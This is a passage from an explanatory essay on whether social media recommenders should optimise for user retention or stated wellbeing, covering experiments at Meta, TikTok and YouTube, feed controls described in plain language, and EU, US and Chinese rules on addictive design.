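A user who returns the next day has had time to reflect, and longer tests sometimes reverse the results of short ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook switched off several of its quality rules for a random group of users, including those against clickbait and pages built to carry advertisements. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. When YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's within three months. Companies usually decide whether to launch a feature after one or two weeks, which would have been too soon to see the reversal in either case.

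Retention takes a long time to measure, and the result gives little guidance on which weights in a scoring formula to change. Testing many combinations of weights takes many large experiments that run for months. Ordinary logs are quicker to analyse but misleading, because people who write many comments differ from others in ways that also affect whether they return. Engineers at the workshop nevertheless agreed that retention tends to correlate with actions that take effort or intent, such as writing a longer comment, following an author or bookmarking a post.

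Platforms can also ask people whether they will return. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta in *Retentive Relevance*. Right after a video, they asked users to rate on a five-point scale how likely they were to come back to the platform for similar posts. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025. They asked separate groups of users whether a video was worth their time or matched their interests.

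The researchers then trained a model to predict whether each person would come back the next day and watch more than a trivial amount of video. It used 28 days of the person's history, that day's activity, the person's age group and details of the video. They measured how much each survey answer improved the prediction:

| Information used | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
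|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Likelihood of returning | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Match with interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Bakhshi and colleagues take this as evidence that their question is better, and for predicting return visits it is. But the third row suggests that whether a video was worth someone's time has little bearing on whether they return the next day. If so, return visits are a poor substitute for asking people whether their time was well spent. One answer about one video is limited evidence, since a link could still emerge over hundreds of videos. Meta reports that UTIS improved retention, although it relies on the interest question, which added almost nothing here.

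Bakhshi and colleagues then built a model that predicts the answer to their question for any video. The ranker boosts a video when the predicted probability of a favourable answer is above 0.76, demotes it when that probability is below 0.38, and otherwise leaves it alone. In a 14-day A/B test, this cut "not interested" taps by 2.6% and reported content by 1.36%. Sessions per user rose by 0.030% (±0.026), so the gain in retention is tiny and only just distinguishable from zero. The researchers acknowledge that neither a next-day prediction nor a two-week test can establish longer-term value to users.

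The wording of the question is also a problem, because users can predict that they will return without approving of the habit. The woman who regrets her two hours would truthfully answer that she is very likely to return, since she has done so every night for a year. Longer horizons can also reward a system for changing its users, as described earlier.

### "Not interested"

Users can also tell a platform directly what they want. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested TikTok's "Not Interested" button with automated accounts. They trained an account to show interest in a topic, copied its viewing history to several new accounts, and then had each new account behave differently for 200 videos. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them and 4.75% for accounts that tapped "Not Interested".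 The 4.75% share was not clearly different from the share for accounts with no viewing history.

The button therefore works, at least when a bot presses it every time. Real users first have to find it in the "share" menu or hold a finger on the video to bring it up. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, got similar results with YouTube's version, which removed 88% of unwanted recommendations on average. But 44% of the people they surveyed did not know it existed.

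Kaplan and colleagues next had some accounts go back to watching the topic they had rejected. They counted a relapse when such an account received significantly more of the topic than a twin that kept rejecting it:

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

In these five runs, new behaviour overrode the earlier statement. For cooking, this may be what the user wants, since people do change their minds. But someone trying to stop gambling might prefer that an explicit refusal still apply after a lapse. TikTok can't distinguish a change of mind from a lapse using views alone.

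At most of the platforms that Cunningham and colleagues heard from, only a few percent of people used any control beyond following accounts. One platform raised participation as much as tenfold by making a control easier to find and prompting people to use it. Defaults also have a large effect. According to an internal Meta document from 2021 that Cunningham and colleagues quote, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to choose to, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

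### Feeds described in ordinary language

Language models now let people describe the feed they want instead of rejecting posts one at a time, and the large platforms adopted the idea within a year. Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm" in December 2025 and had extended it to the whole app by June 2026. It lists the topics that shape a user's recommendations and lets them type in others to see more or less of (Instagram, *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm*, 2025). Facebook added a chatbot for the same purpose in October 2026 (Hutchinson, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, 2026). On 22 October, YouTube began letting American viewers type a request such as "guided meditations under 10 minutes" and keep the result as a separate feed (Rijo, *YouTube lifts custom feed limit to 3, or 8 for Premium members*, 2026).

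Platforms give these requests a lesser role than behaviour. A "Dear Algo" request on Threads, Meta's text network, changes the feed for only three days, according to the company's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). YouTube's prompts expire after 30 days without use and work only for people who leave their watch history switched on, so people can't use them instead of the behavioural record. Requests on Threads are also public posts, which gives people a reason to ask for what sounds good, whereas YouTube's custom feeds are private.

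People are not very good at describing what they want, either. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an interview that helps users find gaps in their descriptions. Participants significantly preferred Bluesky feeds based on the interview to feeds based on what they had written unaided. In *PILOT*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) had ten people compare sets of controls for a Bluesky feed. Participants used broad instructions to set a direction, reactions to single posts to refine it and filters to remove things. More controls didn't necessarily feel like more work, and being able to check and fix the result mattered more.

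*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension designed to apply people's stated wishes while they scroll through YouTube Shorts. A user writes down something she wants to see more of or avoid, and a language model turns it into a list of the kinds of video that fit. The extension identifies upcoming videos, describes each one from its title, tags and three still images, and compares the description with her list. If the match is uncertain, the extension asks her about it as she watches.

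Compass also has to influence what YouTube recommends. If fewer than 6% of the videos the user has seen in the past 48 hours match one of her wishes, the extension searches for suitable videos, then watches and likes them in a background tab. This gives the recommender signals of interest without waiting for her to produce them. When this doesn't work, Compass inserts videos into the feed directly, and it deletes those she wanted to avoid before they reach the screen.

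In a ten-day trial, eight people used Compass and seven used a version in which they had to visit a settings page to change their wishes or update the feed.

| Average per person | Compass | Settings page |
|---|---|---|
| Changes made to existing wishes | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Share of feed that matched what they wanted more of | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on it | 58.7% | 21.0% |

One person with the settings page forgot that the system existed. Part of the difference in the feeds is automatic, because Compass inserted 107 videos itself, but people also chose to spend more time on the matching videos. Compass users reported more control over their feeds. They also rated their time as better spent, but that difference was not statistically significant. The trial recruited its 15 participants through personal connections, and with so few people it could have detected only a large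 effect. It shows that software can keep a feed close to what people have written down, but not whether they are better off as a result.

### Retention as the final judge

A survey or a control reaches users only if it passes a company's launch process. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a company can pursue a goal: the weights in the scoring formula, the results that decide whether a feature launches, the targets a team must meet over six to twelve months, and the headline figures for the whole company. A company can add predicted survey answers to the formula while keeping daily users and revenue as its headline figures, though some companies also set targets for quality.

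Meta's announcement of UTIS fits this description, reporting that every use of the model improved "tier 0" retention metrics, presumably the ones that matter most to the company. Bakhshi and colleagues went further and judged survey questions by how well they predict return visits. "Was this video worth your time?" failed that test. *MTRec* (2025) uses no surveys. It infers a user's private satisfaction, or "mental reward", from her behaviour, assuming that she acts to maximise it. This method can detect a misleading headline, because a disappointed reader avoids similar stories afterwards, but if she keeps giving in to a temptation she regrets, it counts each repetition as evidence of satisfaction. *MTRec* presents a 7% rise in viewing time as evidence of success.

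If a company keeps a survey-based ranker only when retention rises, surveys help to generate ideas and behaviour decides which of them survive. How much this matters depends on how closely retention and welfare are related. Suppose a company tries many changes, and that their effects on retention and on users' welfare are both normally distributed around zero, with a correlation of *r*. If it ships every change that raises retention, the share of shipped changes that lower welfare is

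1/2 − arcsin(*r*)/π

| Correlation (*r*) | Shipped changes that lower welfare | Average gain in welfare, relative to choosing by welfare itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 44% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 80% |

The percentages in the middle column also give the share of helpful changes that the company would reject.

Platforms reply, with some evidence, that satisfaction and retention often move together. In the Facebook and YouTube experiments, higher quality did better in the long run. Bakhshi and colleagues found fewer complaints and slightly more sessions, and believe that designing for users' intentions can resolve the conflict between growth and responsibility. Retention is also practical because a company can measure it for every user and nobody has to interpret it. In the table, users are better off on average whenever the correlation is positive, and a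 company that requires both survey answers and retention to rise will avoid many of the harmful changes.

Published successes don't show how strongly survey answers correlate with retention. If a company ships only the changes that raise both, the two will rise together in every change it ships, even if they are unrelated across all the changes it tried. Changes that improved people's answers but lowered retention would be informative, but companies have little reason to publish them. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention. Others did not report this, and the reviewers knew of no clear public evidence on the question.

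People also return for reasons other than satisfaction. In the experiment that paid people to use social media less, habit still affected their use six weeks after the payments stopped, so a design that strengthens a habit can raise retention without making users better off. Social pressure can also keep people on an app. The students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok were regular users. Even without habit or social pressure, a return visit shows only that opening the app seemed better to the user than not opening it. In the two-selves model, a platform could reduce the value of the user's visits from 5 to just above 0 without changing its retention figures.

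### An independent measure of welfare

A measure of welfare that doesn't depend on retention would have to include people who leave. Some platforms ask users about their last session when they reopen the app, which misses anyone who was so unhappy with it that they stayed away. A better method is to choose a random sample at the start of an A/B test and email everyone in it later, whether or not they still use the app. The questions should cover whole days or weeks, including whether people slept well and spent their time as they meant to, because someone can be satisfied with every video and still regret how they spent the evening. Asking at different times of day would show whether the answers depend on tiredness or mood.

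Meta has already run a survey, called TRIPS, that asks people what they have experienced over the past seven days, including bullying, misinformation and unwanted nudity. Researchers at the University of Southern California's Neely Center have independently reproduced many results of this kind. Answers about specific experiences like these respond to ranking changes much more readily than general well-being does. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change to its ranking and found no difference in well-being. Cunningham and colleagues report that effects on well-being are typically smaller than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months.

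Detecting small effects requires large samples, which the biggest companies have. A test needs about 6,300 answers in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and about 157,000 in each to detect one of 0.01. Meta tested UTIS on more than 10 million people, so a response rate just over 3% would have been enough to detect the smaller effect, provided that the people who answered resembled those who didn't. The company could check the answers against choices that require people to give something up, such as setting and keeping a daily limit.

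Engineers would also have to keep the measure out of training. Once they fit a ranker to a survey question, they will tend to find ways to raise the scores without helping the people who answer. It would be safer for a team with no stake in growth, ideally outside the company, to choose the questions in advance and report the results for heavy users, teenagers and other groups as well as the average.

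Finally, the company would have to let the results override retention, both to block a launch that raises it and to approve one that lowers it. In the two-selves example, making the feed less moreish would help the user but shorten her sessions. She would see fewer advertisements per session, so the company would have to decide beforehand how much revenue it would give up for a given gain in welfare.

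## How do regulators and courts treat observed use?

Regulators and judges, like ranking engineers, can see what people did and have to decide whether it shows what those people wanted. The law normally assumes that adults intend what they do, so an adult can watch videos for three hours a night without anyone's permission. Lawmakers mostly depart from this assumption when the user is a child, or when they think a company has made it hard to stop.

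### Duties under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on platforms, places its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires their providers to assess the "systemic risks" of these services, including risks to physical and mental wellbeing, and to consider how their recommender systems contribute. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.

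Article 27 requires a platform's terms and conditions to set out the main parameters of its recommender system, meaning the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. It doesn't require numbers, so a company can list likes, replies and watch time without publishing their weights, although X published its own.

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. This version can be a chronological feed or a list of the most-watched videos in the country. Such a list still treats behaviour as preference, but it pools the behaviour of all users. The personalised feed can remain the default.

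In October 2025, after the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom sued, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make its non-personalised feed easier to reach and to stop switching Dutch users back to the personalised one. In effect, the order gave more weight to a user's one explicit choice of feed than to the fact that she didn't repeat it every time she opened the app.

### The findings against TikTok and Meta

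The European Commission, which enforces these duties, has used Articles 34 and 35 against designs it considers addictive. It announced preliminary findings against TikTok in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) and against Meta in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). TikTok's reply appears in Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026), and Meta's in ABC News' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle design features it calls addictive* (2026).

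| | TikTok, 6 February 2026 | Facebook and Instagram, 10 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Features named | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications, highly personalised recommendations | The same four |
| Evidence the company allegedly disregarded | Minors' use at night, how often people open the app | Minors' use at night, how optimising reels and stories could lead to excessive use |
| Faults in existing tools | Time limits are easy to dismiss; parental controls take time and skill | The same, and wellbeing tips sit on a separate page |
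| Changes sought | Disable infinite scroll "over time", add effective breaks, adapt the recommender | Turn autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, add effective breaks, make the recommender "less engagement-oriented" |
| Company's reply | The findings are "categorically false and entirely meritless" | They overlook Teen Accounts, which let parents block Instagram at night and cap use at 15 minutes a day |

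The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. For Meta that is around $12 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*). For TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, it would be about $11 billion if 2025 turnover reached the $186 billion the company reportedly hoped for.

The Commission says that a constant supply of new content shifts users' brains into "autopilot mode", and that research links this to compulsive behaviour and weaker self-control. It alleges that the companies failed to assess this risk properly and to reduce it. To establish that, it doesn't have to prove that anyone's use on a particular evening was involuntary, which makes its case much easier than one that depends on the state of mind of millions of people.

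The argument is weakest in what it infers from usage figures. If a user opens TikTok thirty times a day, the Commission treats that as an indicator of compulsive use, while a product team could treat it as a sign of satisfaction. The number alone supports neither reading. Use at night is a little more informative, because most teenagers need the sleep, but a fifteen-year-old awake at one in the morning may be enjoying every video. The companies also have records of users who set a limit and then repeatedly override it, which would be better evidence because those users told the app beforehand what they wanted.

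According to *TikTok and the Digital Fairness Act*, TikTok has argued that the science of digital addiction is still evolving and that screen time alone is a poor proxy for harm. The second point is right, but it also weakens the case for ranking videos by watch time, because the time a user spends watching doesn't establish whether the videos were good or bad for her.

Both sets of findings cover adults as well as children, although the evidence on night-time use concerns minors. The Commission also estimates that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on TikTok (McNeil, 2026, *EU finds TikTok violates its digital rule book*).

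### Rabbit holes

The Commission went further in November, when it objected to the way TikTok learns from behaviour. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a loop in which the more someone interacts with a type of video, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission considers this repetition harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. TikTok called these findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

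A viewer who watches ten sad videos in a row may want company in her sadness, or may be unable to stop watching. The Commission does not need to decide which is true, because it assesses how the sequence affects people. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined how TikTok assessed such effects in its 2025 risk report. TikTok rated the severity of "online engagement risks" as medium-high and their probability as likely, and said that its safeguards reduced the overall risk from medium-high to medium. It described minors and adults separately but gave a single set of ratings for the whole category.

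TikTok's main safeguard is software that avoids recommending too many similar videos in a row on themes that are allowed but could become a problem when repeated. The report doesn't specify how many is too many. As evidence for its medium rating, TikTok cited removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola objects that the software deals with videos that don't break the rules, so removals can't show whether someone still gets a fifth video on the same theme. The report also measures TikTok's user tools by how many people adopt them rather than what the tools achieve. An A/B test that counted runs of similar videos with and without the safeguard would measure its effect more directly.

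### Does the law cover autoplay?

Articles 34 and 35 do not mention autoplay, infinite scroll or engagement. Julian Morgan argues in Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) that this makes the legal basis for the findings weak. An authority may punish a company only under a rule clear enough for the company to know beforehand what it had to do. In Morgan's view, Meta could hardly have worked out from a duty to reduce systemic risks that it had to turn autoplay off by default. The Commission could have issued guidelines on addictive design first, as it did on protecting minors, but chose not to. Morgan objects to the method, but thinks the harm is real and action overdue.

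Recital 83, part of the DSA's explanatory preamble, says that interface design that stimulates "behavioural addictions" may pose risks to wellbeing. A recital can guide how a court interprets the law but can't create a duty by itself. Recital 83 makes it harder for a company to argue that it had no reason to assess addictive design, but gives less support to the demand for a particular default.

By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no final decision or binding commitments in the addictive-design cases. It fined X about seventeen months after issuing preliminary findings in that case. At the same pace, it would decide on TikTok's design in July 2027 and Meta's in December 2027, before any appeals. Morgan sees the findings as an opening move in a negotiation, since the DSA allows a company to offer binding changes and avoid a long dispute.

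### The Digital Fairness Act

The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November 2026, would address some of this uncertainty. It would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the KIDS Act, a proposal on children's safety, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The European Parliament had called for legislation on such design in December 2023.

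EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes a proposed EU law that would cover every trader with an online interface, including companies too small for the DSA's strictest duties. It would prohibit interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for widespread infringements. The rules would apply twelve months after the law enters into force. Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions on the proposal.

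The Commission's 2021 guidance on the existing directive already treats continuing to scroll through a feed as a decision that a trader can influence unfairly, so scrolling can count as "economic behaviour" even though the user pays nothing. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the impact assessment for the new proposal estimates the measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including the value of lost time. That is about €30 per EU resident. Such estimates have to separate lost hours from enjoyed ones, which a log of viewing time doesn't do.

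The proposal would add an off switch for addictive features (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The Commission's public consultation had asked whether people should be able to turn such features off or whether a stricter rule should keep them off by default, possibly only for minors, unless people opt in (Osborne Clarke, *Digital Regulation*). At an event reported in AK Europa's *Digital Fairness Act*, Commission official Maria-Myrto Kanellopoulou said that bans should generally be avoided, except potentially for minors.

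Requiring an off switch is less strict than requiring autoplay to be off by default, which is what the Commission wants from Meta. The digital-rights network EDRi had argued for the stricter rule in *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), which also proposed presuming a design unfair if it removes cues to stop. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises EDRi, says the proposal still leaves too much to users. The evidence on defaults supports that criticism, since very few of Meta's users hid like counts when they had to change the setting themselves.

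### K.G.M. against Meta and YouTube

In the United States, a Los Angeles jury had to judge one person's use of social media. The plaintiff, a young woman known by the initials K.G.M., claimed that Meta and YouTube had designed their services negligently and failed to warn users of the dangers. She says she became addicted to the companies' platforms as a child. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. American law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so the jurors could not hold the content of the posts and videos against the companies. Her case therefore rested on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay.

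Both sides used K.G.M.'s logs. On her heaviest day, she spent 16 hours on Instagram. When her lawyer asked Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about that day, he said it sounded like "problematic use", which he distinguished from clinical addiction. YouTube's lawyers pointed out that she watched Shorts, its endless feed, for an average of about a minute a day. An average that low is some evidence against compulsion on Shorts, though she could still have had a few very long nights. Meta's lawyers blamed her difficulties on troubles in her life that began before she used its apps.

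Her lawyers also showed the jury internal documents. In one exchange, a Meta employee jokingly compared Instagram to a drug and the staff to pushers. A Google document likened some of the company's products to a casino. Such remarks don't measure anyone's self-control. But a court can order a company to hand over its emails, and internal documents can help show whether the company misread its users or understood them and carried on. Usage data can't show this, because in the two-selves model both kinds of company end up with the same ten-item sessions.

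In March 2026 the jury found that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff, and awarded her $6 million. It didn't have to find that every hour of her use was involuntary. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed, and by mid-July YouTube had too (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

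The case was a bellwether, a test trial meant to help the parties judge what many similar claims are worth. It doesn't settle how the law should treat adults. K.G.M. started using Instagram as a child, and a jury might well have less sympathy for someone who started at thirty.

### American laws on addictive feeds

In 2024, California and New York passed laws that define an addictive feed by the data it uses rather than by whether it causes compulsive use. Broadly, a feed is "addictive" if it selects or ranks user-generated posts using information associated with the user or her device. Search results and posts from authors she has asked to follow don't count. The laws therefore come close to separating stated from revealed preference. A platform may show a fourteen-year-old what she requested, but it needs a parent's consent to rank posts by what she lingered on.

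This definition is easy to apply because nobody has to diagnose the user, but it is both too broad and too narrow. It classes a personalised feed of calculus tutorials as addictive even if a student uses it for ten minutes a week, but excludes an endless chronological feed of prank videos from accounts she follows. Both laws let adults keep their personalised feeds, although they may have to prove their age.

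NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged the California law on free speech grounds. It argues that choosing and ordering posts is an editorial act, like laying out a newspaper. The Supreme Court had accepted much of this argument in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned platforms that apply their own content standards. But the majority left open whether the same protection covers feeds that respond solely to how users behave online.

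Companies often say in public that their feeds simply reflect what each user likes. The truer that is, the harder it is to present the feed as the company's own message. A company claiming protection as an editor would do better to emphasise its own decisions, such as X's weight of −234 for a predicted report or a rule that ranks clickbait lower. Users can object separately, because minors also have a right to receive lawful speech.

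In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let most of the California law stand at that stage. It held that whether a feed is expressive depends on the facts about each company's algorithm, which NetChoice couldn't establish on behalf of all its members. But it blocked a rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default, because that rule singled out a particular kind of content. Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own suits. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the attorney general finalises the detailed rules she proposed in September 2025.

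### China's rules on recommendation algorithms

China regulates recommender systems directly, for adults as well as children. Its *Provisions on the Administration of Algorithmic Recommendation in Internet Information Services* have applied since 1 March 2022. Article 8 prohibits algorithmic models that induce users to become addicted or to spend excessively. Article 17 requires platforms to offer either recommendations that don't target personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch algorithmic recommendations off. Platforms must also let users select or delete the tags about them that the system uses. Article 18 adds protections for minors, including a ban on using recommendations to induce internet addiction. Services able to influence public opinion must file details of their algorithms with the authorities.

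The *Provisions* set no threshold for addiction, such as a number of hours or failed attempts to stop, so officials have wide discretion over what counts as proof. In Beijing Review's *Who Is Accountable for Society's Addiction to Scrolling?* (2026), Pan Gaofeng of the *Xinmin Evening News* says users of Hongguo, ByteDance's app for short dramas, spend an average of 150 minutes a day on it. He describes a gap between the written rules and how products work in practice, and asks whether autoplay could be off by default and whether users could reach the switch for personalised recommendations from the first screen. He also wants regulators to examine whether algorithms reward completion rates and time spent, which would bring the training signal under review.

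Hongguo used to give viewers credits for watching, but it has dropped them and added rest reminders. The remaining viewing is now slightly better evidence of interest in the dramas, because people no longer earn credits for leaving them running. Another contributor, Jin Taiyan, points out that one company's change isn't an industry-wide change, and calls for rules that outsiders can verify.

### Whose preferences does a default express?

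Critics object that such rules replace users' preferences with the regulator's. China's *Provisions* show how far this can go, since Article 6 also requires platforms to uphold "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy". European officials claim no such power, but they too are deciding that some viewing is worse for users than whatever those users would have done instead, and many users would disagree about their own viewing. Like the philosophical case against paternalism, the objection is strongest for adults who understand what they are choosing.

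The usual reply is that changing a default leaves the choice open, because anyone who wants autoplay can turn it back on. Some default has to exist, and at present it is set by a company that earns money from viewing. Another reason to start with autoplay off is that a company that wants people to watch more has reason to make an off switch hard to reach, as Netflix's was, but would make an on switch easy to find. If autoplay improves each evening by 0.1 units and turning it on takes 0.2 units of effort, a viewer who likes autoplay makes up for that effort in two evenings, compared with twenty in the earlier example of a hard-to-find off switch.

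This reply works for autoplay, but it covers only part of what the Commission wants. A "less engagement-oriented" recommender changes what everyone sees, and the findings don't mention a switch to restore the old one. The Commission also faults the current break reminders for being easy to dismiss, but making them harder to dismiss would leave users less free to choose. Parental consent gives the choice to the parent, which is easier to defend for a nine-year-old than for a seventeen-year-old.

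A company could also turn an easy on switch into a nuisance by asking about autoplay every time someone opens the app, until she agrees just to stop the questions. Her "yes" would then be no better evidence of what she wants than her earlier failure to find the off switch. A regulator could limit the company to asking once, with both answers equally prominent, and require it to publish how many adults and how many minors choose each.
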